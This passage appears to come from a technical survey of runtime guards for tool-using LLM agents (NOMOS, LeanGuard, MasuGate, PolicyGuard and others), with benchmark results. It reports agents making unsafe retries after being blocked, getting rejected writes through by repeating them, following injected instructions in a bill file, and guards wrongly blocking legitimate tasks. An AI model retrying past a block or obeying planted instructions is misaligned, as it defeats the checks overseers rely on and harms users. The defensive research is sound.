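The reference is in another table. An older edition of the PostgreSQL manual explains that an update at Read Committed can see concurrent changes to the row it is updating, but not those transactions' changes to other rows. If a new job has inserted its reference but not yet committed, the subquery finds nothing, the agent deletes the file, and the job then commits a reference to a deleted file. This is write skew again, and the epoch guard has the same weakness when its counter is in a separate table.

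Zheng and colleagues needed a lock that both writers take before they act to close this gap. The agent's transaction could lock the file's row before it looks for references, and any job that adds a reference would have to lock that row first. As with the lock for the advisor cap, this works only if every program that writes to the reference table takes the lock, including programs that have nothing to do with agents.

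### What agents do after a block

A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested how the feedback an agent receives after being blocked affects whether it does, adding Llama-3.2-3B to the three original models. They gave the agents each kind of feedback in 1,839 dangerous cases, where the right response was to stop.

| Feedback after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a new read from a replica | 48.2% |
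| The version changed, with a new read of the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed | 5.2% |
| A safety condition failed, and which one | 1.6% |

A replica is a copy of the database that may lag behind the original. If it still shows the old data, a retry looks sensible to the agent. When an earlier change was slow to become visible, agents retried 81.9% of the time. Giving agents current data roughly halved the overall retry rate, but they still retried in about a quarter of the cases, even though the data gave them reason not to.

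Telling the agent that a safety condition had failed gave the largest improvement over the current-data notice. Naming the condition helped less, reducing unsafe retries by 8.8 percentage points for Llama and 5.0 for Gemma but making no difference for Qwen or Phi. This only partly agrees with the Data Flow Control experiments, in which a specific message greatly improved task completion. An agent may need only a short notice to stop, but more information to find another way to finish the task.

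A predicate guard will block an unsafe retry for the same reason it blocked the first attempt, but a version guard may let it through, because an agent that has reread the row can supply the current version number. The usual pattern of refreshing and retrying is safe only if whoever retries also checks what changed.

The test did not measure the opposite mistake, in which an agent abandons legitimate work because it was wrongly blocked. If a condition is out of date, an agent told that a safety condition has failed will probably stop, leaving the task undone. If the message named the condition, the agent or a person could at least report that the rule looks wrong.

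### ATR: decisions that depend on several systems

ShiftGuard's predicate guard works best when the facts it checks are in the database the agent is changing. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATR for decisions that rest on facts from several places. In its example, an agent proposes a refund of £80 under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. Meanwhile, the customer might edit their name, someone might lower the limit to £90 or £50, or a second worker might pay out the same refund. Each of these changes raises a version number, but only the £50 limit and the duplicate refund make the payment wrong.

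ATR records the facts behind each pending action and the conditions those facts must satisfy. When a fact changes, ATR tests only the conditions that depend on it. It can then keep the action, refresh details such as the name, have the agent plan again, or block the action. Planning again suits a change such as a corrected report that the product was not defective, because the refund no longer makes sense but the customer may still need help.

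Lyu and colleagues report that ATR made no wrong decisions in 210,000 runs, while a simple version check made the agent replan after all 84,000 harmless changes. The runs repeated only 15 cases and involved no language model. The rules that defined each case also determined the right answer, so the result is circular in the same way as ShiftGuard's. It mainly shows that the code works and that selective checking is fast. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and a full scan took 2,596 microseconds.

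Lyu and colleagues' tests of how ATR fails are more useful. When the refund limit was in another system and changed after ATR's check, a final check of only the order's version let the invalid refund through in all 100 runs. Checking the policy's version as well stopped all 100. This works only if the database that issues the refund can check both versions at once, which many outside services do not allow. ATR also depends on a complete record of which facts matter. When the researchers randomly dropped the link to a critical fact 5% of the time, about 5% of the unsafe actions got through.

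### MasuGate: keeping an approval valid

A check at commit can stop a write that is no longer valid, but it cannot keep the write valid while the agent waits. MasuGate, a system presented in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), can do both. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits and two agents each want to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. If both transfers are checked before either goes through, both pass and the team ends up spending 11 credits. This is also write skew, because the transfers change different accounts.

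In MasuGate, each policy lists the names of the shared facts it reads, such as a team's budget, and each operation lists the names of those it changes. The system locks those names in PostgreSQL while it checks the policy and makes the change. Operations on other budgets can continue. In a test with 256 simultaneous transfers and room for only 50, MasuGate allowed exactly 50. Cedar, a policy engine that received the current spending in each request, allowed about 81.

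The locks are held only briefly, so they do not protect the budget while a manager takes an hour to approve a purchase. MasuGate can check the budget again after the approval, but another purchase may have used up the money by then. In Peng and Wu's test, with competing transfers against the same budgets, every approval became unusable before it could take effect. No unsafe write occurred, but the purchase did not happen and the manager's time was wasted.

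The alternative is to reserve the money when the request goes to the manager. When MasuGate did this, every approved transfer went through. However, it immediately refuses any competing transfer that needs the reserved money. If the manager then rejects the first request, the refusal was unnecessary. Reservations also slowed unrelated work under heavy load. With 64 teams, only 12.4% of the unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval window, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate checked again at the end.

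Peng and Wu tested the system with scripted workloads and no language model. In the most realistic one, a purchasing workflow with shared budgets and stock, both versions of MasuGate completed 70.6 valid purchases on average. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, of which 59.0 were valid. As with the constraint indexes and the shared lock, the guarantee covers only writes that go through MasuGate. It does not cover, for example, an administrator's script that spends directly from the same budget.

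## Written policies compiled into checks on tool calls: NOMOS

ShiftGuard's designers wrote their safety conditions by hand, then listed five hazards that those conditions missed. Many companies already list conditions in a policy document for their staff, such as when a customer may cancel a flight. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into rules for a guard that checks tool calls. A language model helps write the rules, but the guard doesn't use one to check calls against them.

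The main test of NOMOS is τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a customer simulated by another model. The agent has a written policy in its prompt, some tools that read a database and some that change it. The benchmark has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, and it scores each conversation mainly by whether the database ends up in the correct state. In some tasks the agent should change nothing, because the policy forbids what the customer wants. The tools carry out many calls that break the policy, so the agent can make an unsafe write without receiving an error.

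### From a sentence to a rule

The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS processes it in four passes:

1. The parse pass splits the document into clauses and records the section that each one came from.
2. In the extract pass, a language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to express each rule as "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list, and name the tools to guard. For this sentence it chooses the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The model goes through the document five times because its answers vary.
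3. The resolve pass checks that the tool exists, that the condition can work with that tool, and that no other rule contradicts this one. A vote then keeps the rules that appeared in most of the five extractions.
4. The materialize pass writes the surviving rules to a file, along with a report of every rejection and repair.

The result for this sentence is:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       FORBIDDEN
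condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tools:      update_reservation_flights
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

Only the extract pass uses a language model. Rules have two types: FORBIDDEN, which blocks a call while the rule's condition is true, and PRECONDITION, which blocks a call until the condition is true. The rule that a customer must first confirm a change is a PRECONDITION. The condition determines the type because, in an earlier version, the model chose the type and sometimes got it backwards.

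People wrote the list of 34 conditions for the three kinds of business and the code that evaluates each one. A clause that matches none of these conditions cannot become a rule.

When the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the guard looks up the cabin in the facts it has collected from earlier tool results and the customer's messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so tricking the agent into writing "the customer has approved this" doesn't affect the decision. The decision takes microseconds. If the cabin is basic economy, the guard returns an error with the rule and the policy sentence it came from, and the agent can try something else.

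If no tool result has shown the cabin, the FORBIDDEN rule lets the change through, whereas a PRECONDITION rule blocks the call if its supporting fact is missing. The facts can also be out of date because the guard does not reread the reservation before the write. τ²-bench does not test for this kind of race.

The example rule also blocks some legitimate changes. It appears to match the policy sentence, which is clear, but the tool does more than that sentence covers. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, and another part of the policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights. Yu and colleagues examined 15 calls that the rule would have refused in otherwise successful runs. All 15 were attempts to change only the cabin, and the rule would have wrongly blocked at least four of them.

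### Defects in the extracted rules

Other rules would have failed more obviously. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no retail conversation could have got past authentication.

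NOMOS finds such defects with two hand-written tables. One lists the tools that can clear each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. Let T be the set of tools that a rule guards, E the tools that can clear its condition, and W the tools that write. The checks are simple operations on these sets:

| Defect | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that it depends on | Authentication is required before the customer lookup | Remove E from T |
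| The rule demands confirmation for reads | The customer must approve a check of the flight status | Keep only the tools in both T and W |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | A rule about a list of items guards a change of address | Remove that tool from T |
| Nothing can clear the condition | Authentication is required, but the airline has no tool for it | Reject the rule if E is empty of available tools |

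If no tools remain in T, NOMOS rejects the rule. It also rejects rules that apply to all tools when it can't narrow them down.

The compiler kept 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for retail. Most of the others were duplicates, because a clause that the model extracts correctly all five times produces five candidates for one rule.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, applied to all tools | 11 | 2 |
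| Rejected, read a missing argument | 8 | 0 |
| Rejected, nothing could clear the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected, too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 79 | 53 |

NOMOS also repaired five airline candidates that required confirmation for reads, four retail candidates that blocked the authentication tools, and one retail candidate that read a missing argument. In total, 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates had a structural defect. No candidate referred to a nonexistent tool.

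Yu and colleagues gave a better idea of how much the checks matter in a second experiment, where they compiled a fixed set of candidates with and without them. Every rule could function with all the checks, but 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function without any. The problem remained when a stronger, frontier model did the extraction. Six of its 91 candidates read a missing argument, and one rule would have refused every airline call until the customer authenticated, although no tool could authenticate customers.

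The checks examine each rule largely on its own, so NOMOS will load two rules without a warning even if each blocks the tool that the other depends on. The checks also cannot detect when a rule means something different from its clause, as with the cabin upgrades.

### Replaying the rules over past transcripts

To find rules that run but do the wrong thing, NOMOS replays old transcripts of an unguarded agent. For each rule and each tool it guards, NOMOS counts how many calls in successful runs the rule would have refused. A good rule should rarely refuse such calls. The replay needs no language model or new tests, and unlike provisional enforcement, it needs no live traffic.

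It caught one bad rule, in a trial compilation of the telecom policy. The policy tells the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send them. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs (95.9%). The same condition also applied to a tool for resuming a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so removing the payment tool from the rule was enough.

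NOMOS flags a rule for a given tool if the rule would refuse at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. Yu and colleagues set the threshold below 100% because the bad telecom rule had allowed two calls, so the choice is based on a single example. No airline or retail rule reached 90%. The highest rate was for the rule requiring confirmation before booking a flight, which would have refused 5 of 6 calls (83.3%). With so few calls, refusing the sixth as well would have put it over the threshold.

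The 90% threshold can pass a wrong rule and fail a correct one. The basic-economy rule passed the replay even though it blocks permitted upgrades, because a rule that does harm in one kind of case can still look reasonable on average. A correct rule can fail because agents sometimes complete a task while breaking the policy. Many of the refusals in the replay were for such violations, at least on a strict reading of the policy, because the agent had made two changes after one confirmation. A real agent would also respond to a refusal, perhaps by asking for confirmation again, whereas the recording just continues.

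The replay also cannot detect missing rules or test rules for tools that no successful run used. For example, one airline rule guarded the tool for issuing travel certificates, which never appeared in a successful run. Yu and colleagues describe the replay as a screen and not a certificate, which seems right. It can find a disastrous rule before deployment with little effort.

### Violations, and the writes that disappeared

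In the main experiment, Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, played both the agent and the customer. The experiment included 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs with the guard, and the same number without it. Yu and colleagues counted violations using separate reference rules they wrote by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. The last column below is the number of writes minus the number of violations.

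| Domain | Guard | Writes that took effect or reached the tool | Violations | Violation rate | Other writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline | On | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Retail | Off | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Retail | On | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

The airline violation rate fell by a factor of about 26, but that rate excludes the 226 calls the guard refused. A guard that blocked every write except one valid one would have a violation rate of zero, so the counts are more informative. Violations fell from 234 to 3, while other writes fell only from 119 to 113. On these figures, the guard removed nearly all the bad writes and left most of the good ones.

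However, this depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The reference rules require a new "yes" for every write. Under a looser reading, a customer who hears about two changes and agrees to both has confirmed both. The airline violation rate without the guard is then 36.8%, or about 130 violations and 223 valid writes. With the guard there were still only 113 valid writes, about half as many. In retail, the number of valid writes did not fall under either reading.

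The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the guard's refusals in the airline tasks and 84% in retail. In one case, a customer approved a booking, but the agent's call failed because of a data-format error. When the agent retried the same booking, the guard refused because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologized and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule because a retry can differ from what the customer approved. That concern is reasonable, but this refusal looks wrong because the booking was the same and the guard could have compared the two calls.

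The lost writes also affect task success. τ²-bench reports pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k attempts. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded.

| Domain and measure | Guard off | Guard on | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | +8.4 (−1.2 to +18.0) |
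| Airline, pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | +13.2 (+0.8 to +25.6) |
| Retail, pass^1 | 52.4% | 50.2% | −2.2 (−7.9 to +3.5) |
| Retail, pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% | −1.8 (−9.6 to +6.1) |

Yu and colleagues explain the airline gain this way: a forbidden write corrupts the final database, so preventing it gives the agent a chance to recover. But the guard might also raise the pass rate simply by blocking writes, even if the agent never recovers. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that never changed anything might pass up to 48% of the tasks. The guarded agent passed 47.6%.

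The results with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, make this explanation more plausible. With the guard, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs), but it made only 28 writes across all 250 runs, so at least 89 of the successes involved no write. The totals for Gemma are not enough to tell whether the explanation holds, and Yu and colleagues do not report the two kinds of task separately. The guard clearly prevents damage in the airline tasks, but it is less clear that it helps agents complete legitimate changes.

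### Who wrote the reference rules

*NOMOS* has three authors, all employed by Corners, which has not released the compiler or the guard. They also wrote the reference rules used to measure violations. Measuring with these separate rules is much better than measuring with the rules that the guard enforces, because it can reveal clauses that the compiler missed. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved refunds to the wrong payment method or exchanges of an item for itself, which no compiled rule covered.

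The reference rules can't reveal a mistake that they share with the compiled rules. The reference rule for basic economy also forbids cabin upgrades, so it counted 10 upgrades as violations. This makes little difference to the overall rate, but it weakens the finding that the reference rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' airline refusals when Yu and colleagues applied both sets to the transcripts recorded without the guard. Those 228 could include refusals of legitimate upgrades.

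They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the writes, and its judgments matched the reference rules only about half the time. They attributed 30 of the 77 disagreements over the encoded clauses to plain errors by Claude, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. They attributed another 43 to differences of interpretation, mostly about confirmation, and three to gaps in the reference rules. They added two retail rules to fill the gaps, which raised the violation rate with the guard from 3.3% to 6.9%.

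Some parts of the policies are in neither the compiled rules nor the reference rules. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If a clause is missing from both sets, the guard does not enforce it and the violation rate does not include it. The company has published both sets, so readers can check for missing clauses.

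### A legitimate bill that the guard would not pay

τ²-bench mixes tasks that require a write with tasks that require a refusal, so it does not isolate the cost of wrongful blocks. AgentDojo is more useful for this. It pairs ordinary tasks with prompt injections, and it can also run the ordinary tasks alone to measure benign utility. It has four suites, for banking, the chat service Slack, travel and office work.

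AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite. The banking policy produced three rules. The most important one allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.

The NOMOS paper compares its system with Progent, a guard that checks each call against rules on tool names and arguments. In the version of Progent tested, a language model writes new rules for each task from the user's request. The benign-utility results come from 16 banking tasks, each run three times.

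| Guard | Benign utility | Change in points (95% interval) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | | 46.5% |
| NOMOS | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) | 0% |
| Progent | 62.5% | −16.7 (−31.2 to −4.2) | 5.6% |

These percentages correspond to 38, 34 and 30 successful runs out of 48. The difference between NOMOS and Progent is 8.3 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +25.0, so the test does not establish which of them reduces the success rate less. The comparison was also uneven, because Yu and colleagues had revised their banking policy after seeing that it blocked ordinary tasks, and Progent had to generate its rules with the same small Gemma model. They note that Progent's developers reported a loss of only 3 points across AgentDojo, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding.

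The guard refused only three calls in the 48 runs without an attack. Two of the refusals came from a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The guard refused the requested payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the file and the user had never paid that account before. The third refusal stopped the agent from sending a refund to the wrong account. The rest of the drop in utility came from runs in which the guard refused nothing, so it may well be due to chance.

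The rule did what the policy required. In the attacked version of the same task, the bill file contains an instruction to send money to the attacker, and a guard that accepted any account number in the file would have allowed that payment too. Progent's generated rules did not restrict the recipient in this case, and some of the attacks succeeded. A bank could have the agent ask the user to confirm the account number, so in practice the block might add one question rather than leave the bill unpaid. AgentDojo's tasks consist of a single instruction, so no user is available to confirm.

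The other suites show how much the cost depends on the work:

| Suite | Benign utility without guard | Benign utility with guard | Successful attacks without guard | Successful attacks with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

Users often want a chat assistant to act on things it finds, for example to summarize an article that a colleague posted. The link comes from a message rather than from the user, as it would in an attack, so a rule that allows only targets named by the user blocks both the legitimate request and the attack. An earlier compilation for Slack had a benign utility of 57.1%, partly because one rule read an argument that several tools lacked and so never took effect. That compilation let through 15 of 105 attacks.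 Repairing the rule stopped those attacks but reduced benign utility to 14.3%.

The guard let some unwanted payments through even though the attackers' success rate was 0%. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent followed the planted instruction but sent the money to someone already in the transaction history. The rule permits such payments, and the benchmark does not count them as successful attacks.

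### Generated code, Datalog and a model as the guard

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, an IBM Research system that compiles policies into ordinary Python code. A language model first matches each policy statement to the tools it concerns and writes examples of calls that comply with it and calls that break it. The system turns these examples into tests, then has a model write and revise the code until the code passes them or the attempts run out. Code can express conditions that are not on a fixed list, which is an advantage over NOMOS. But if the model misunderstands the policy when it writes the examples, the tests will contain the same mistake.

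The researchers therefore also wrote 61 tests by hand for the airline policy. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, the best model's code passed 82% of them on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The code wrongly blocked calls more often than it wrongly allowed them. Langflow, a tool for building agents, already offers this approach as an optional component called *Policies (Beta)*.

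*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The rules can refer to earlier events and to what influenced a call, conditions that the next section covers in more detail. A policy author can write the rules directly or have a language model translate the written policy into rules. The guard enforces the rules exactly, provided that it intercepts every relevant call and records events correctly. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation has no such guarantee, but they check that some rule covers each requirement and that each rule has a basis in the text.

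Across three frontier models, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline success fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On AgentDojo, where the runs with and without FORGE both also repeated the user's request to the agent, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% but lowered benign utility from 83.7% to 62.5%. Like NOMOS, FORGE improved success rates in customer service but had a serious drawback elsewhere.

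PolicyGuard instead has a language model check every write. The model receives the whole conversation, the policy and a generated checklist for the tool, then either approves the call or explains what the agent still has to do. Kang and colleagues argue that this is necessary because many requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. When they removed the conversation from the model's input, the model blocked every write in the 104 runs that required one. This fits the tax-agent experiments, in which a model judged well only when it had the relevant facts.

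The table compares the systems on airline pass^4. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages over three models.

| System | Agents | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| PolicyGuard | GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| ToolGuard, tested by Kang and colleagues | GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 51.3% |

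The first three systems made agents more reliable by roughly similar amounts, but their developers ran the tests and used different agents. ToolGuard's result comes from a competitor's tests. Its worst result was with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks that required a write, where pass^4 fell from 50.0% to 19.2%. Kang and colleagues attribute this drop to wrongful blocks by code that has no access to the conversation. Their explanation fits the failures in ToolGuard's own tests, though the same group wrote in a later paper that ToolGuard can use the conversation history.

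Checking every write with a model also takes time. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it made 347 model calls in 250 airline runs. The average run took 37.1 seconds with PolicyGuard, compared with 21.3 with NOMOS and 20.1 with no guard. Task success did not differ significantly between the two guards. When a smaller local model did the checking, pass^5 was 16.0%, compared with 32.0% for NOMOS. A company that must keep its data on its own machines may therefore do better with compiled rules, while one with access to a strong model can also use it to enforce clauses that have no exact test.

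These guards all act just before the agent makes a call, which is too late for some policies. More than half of the requirements in the telecom policy concern the order of steps, and much of the troubleshooting involves no write by the agent. PolicyGuard barely helped there, raising pass^4 from 19.3% to 20.2%. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead turned the policy into a graph of required steps and had a model track the agent's position in it after each customer message. This raised pass^4 to 61.4%. However, the system mostly advises the agent, and an agent can get a rejected write through by immediately repeating it.

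## Rules about what must happen first: LeanGuard and Agent-C

Some constraints depend on what has already happened. A retailer might let an agent change an order only after reading it, and only once. Neither the order's row nor the proposed call shows whether the agent has met these conditions, so a guard needs a log of earlier events and a way to state rules about it. NOMOS uses hand-written code to track a few facts of this kind, such as whether a customer's confirmation is still unused. LeanGuard and Agent-C instead provide general languages for rules about the sequence of events. LeanGuard checks a tool call after the model generates it, while Agent-C intervenes during generation.

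Monitors such as MonPoly and DejaVu already check streams of events against rules of this kind, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out. One such rule requires an approval for an object before any irreversible action on that same object.

### Three operators and a five-event log

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, build their rules from three operators that look back over the log:

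- PREVIOUS p is true if p held at the preceding event.
- ONCE p is true if p held at some earlier event.
- p SINCE q is true if q held at some earlier event and p has held at every event after it.

For order 12, the retailer's rule is:

```
ONCE read(12)  AND  NOT ONCE change(12)
```

The table shows the result of evaluating this rule after each of five events. The last column shows how the guard would respond if the agent proposed changing order 12 at that point.

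| Latest event | PREVIOUS read(12) | ONCE read(12) | ONCE change(12) | No change(12) SINCE read(12) | Change allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer logs in | False | False | False | False | No |
| 2. Agent reads order 12 | True | True | False | True | Yes |
| 3. Agent reads order 30 | False | True | False | True | Yes |
| 4. Agent changes order 12 | False | True | True | False | No |
| 5. Agent reads order 12 again | True | True | True | True | No |

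After event 5, the rule still blocks a second change because event 4 stays in the log. A rule that used only the SINCE condition would allow the change because the agent has read the order again. That version would suit a retailer who wants to prevent changes based on old data but allows several changes to one order.

Event 3 makes PREVIOUS false even though nothing has happened to order 12. LeanGuard can avoid this by evaluating an operator only over events that concern the same order, customer or conversation. It can also limit an operator to a time window, for example to require a confirmation within the last ten minutes.

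The log contains only what the guard has recorded. If an employee changes order 12 through another program, ONCE change(12) remains false and the agent may change the order again. A column in the order's row that marks it as changed would be safer, if every program sets that column.

### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. When the agent proposes a tool call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the relevant data from the live system and evaluates three kinds of rules. A permit places the call in an authorized class. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as the customer's confirmation. A forbid blocks the call outright. With permits p, requirements r and forbids f that apply to the call, the decision is:

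```
allow  ⇔  (p₁ or p₂ or …)
          and (r₁ and r₂ and …)
          and not (f₁ or f₂ or …)
          and no rule failed to evaluate
```

A call with no permit is blocked by default, and a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement or a forbid.

The last line makes the guard fail closed, so it blocks the call when it cannot evaluate a rule. Suppose a rule blocks changes to an order whose status is "delivered", and the status is missing. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and blocks the change, whereas a simple program might treat "status is delivered" as false and allow it. PostgreSQL's CHECK constraints and NOMOS's FORBIDDEN rules also allow the operation when information is missing.

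LeanGuard also logs each allowed call before running the tool. If the tool times out, the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the result of the first attempt is unknown. But an attempt that never reached the database can block a legitimate retry.

### What the proof guarantees

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of the rules separately from the program that evaluates them, using an existing Lean library for temporal logic. They order the log from newest to oldest, so "once in the past" becomes "eventually" along the list and SINCE becomes "until". They proved that the program's answer matches this definition for every possible log. The proof covers the complete decision, including error handling. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so checking them adds no work to each call.

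The theorem rules out bugs in the evaluation of rules, but protecting the data also requires three things that it does not establish.

The guard's observations must be accurate. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the screen where customers confirm a change, and it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations. One approval left out the customer's limit on the payment. The snapshot can also become outdated if another writer changes the order before the tool runs, as in the ShiftGuard races.

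LeanGuard also needs complete mediation, because a proof about its decisions has no effect on a call that bypasses it.

The policy must also be right, because the program would correctly evaluate a mistaken rule and the proof would not catch the mistake. An LLM-based tool drafted the policies for the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test NOMOS, and people corrected them. The resulting 45 rules take up 583 lines of Lean and cover only the parts of the written policies that a guard can enforce on tool calls.

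### Why 33 forbidden changes became 1,702 stopped calls

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that it had blocked a call, and once with a guard that also listed the failed rules and gave a hint.

Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they made none, because it runs only calls that its policy allows. It stopped 1,702 calls across the two sets of guarded runs.

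The number of forbidden changes that LeanGuard prevented is not 1,702. The table, in which a call can appear in several rows, shows why the two numbers differ so much.

| Problem with the call | Unguarded runs: calls that failed a rule | Unguarded runs: calls that also changed data | Guarded runs: calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool or arguments | 312 | 0 | 551 |
| Wrong state, such as an order not yet delivered | 36 | 14 | 157 |
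| Missing earlier step or wrong order | 187 | 17 | 411 |
| No authority or consent | 13 | 0 | 572 |
| Prohibited by the policy | 40 | 3 | 313 |
| Fault in the guard's own adapter | – | – | 72 |

There were twice as many guarded runs as unguarded ones. The count of 33 also includes only calls that ran and changed something, while the guard stopped any call that failed a rule, including many that would have done nothing. Of the 551 invalid calls, 534 were attempts to use tools that had no permit in the agent's policy, nearly all of them tools on the customer's own phone. None of the 312 invalid calls in the unguarded runs changed any data.

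Agents also repeated blocked calls. With the bare denial, 983 stopped calls came from only 620 distinct actions.

On the other hand, 33 is probably too low. The unguarded runs didn't record consent, so nobody could check afterward whether the customer had agreed to a change. In the guarded runs, 338 of the stopped calls were writes without a confirmation.

The count of 33 excludes violations of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, but the 1,702 stops include them. These two rules were the only reason for 164 of the stops, about 10%. Most came from the rule that an agent may modify a retail order only once, the same kind of rule as in the example above. Judging by LeanGuard's other rules, the benchmark's policy allowed all 164 actions, so these blocks were wrongful. Some were probably harmless, because Sankar and colleagues also classify 191 denials as attempts to repeat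 something the agent had already done.

### The cost in completed tasks

| Tasks | No guard | Guard with bare denial | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall drop is statistically significant with the bare denial (p = 0.007) but not with feedback (1.8 points, p = 0.21). The result with feedback doesn't show that the guard is harmless, because retail success fell by 7.9 points and gains in the other two domains offset a little less than half of that loss. In a separate test with four runs per task, the 4-billion-parameter model's retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. The strict rule on modifying orders applies only to retail, so it may explain part of the loss, but nobody reran the tasks without it.

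Feedback helped agents recover from a denial. They later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. The evidence that feedback raised task success is weaker, because the two-point difference between the guarded versions could be chance (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with feedback. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with the bare denial, the agent in the feedback run never received a denial, so the message can't have caused those failures.

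### A guard that allows no writes

The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents with ordinary tasks and with prompt injections. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the prompt, while an indirect attack hides it in data the agent reads. LeanGuard's policy for DTap requires a specific grant for each effect of a call. In the experiments, the agent had grants to read the customer's records and public data, but none to write.

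| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Success of direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Success of indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Success on ordinary tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The missing write permissions caused almost all of the loss on ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues examined 1,918 cases that an agent solved without the guard but failed with it. In 992, the guard first stopped the agent from registering a patient, a step the medical tasks required. In another 810, it first blocked some other write that had no grant or approval, such as a booking, a trade or an email. These two groups make up 94% of the cases. Success fell to zero in travel, finance and legal work but barely changed in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require writes.

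These results are therefore weak evidence about rules on the order of events. A read-only database account would probably give a similar trade-off. A useful deployment would have to allow some writes, and some attacks might then succeed by using the same permissions.

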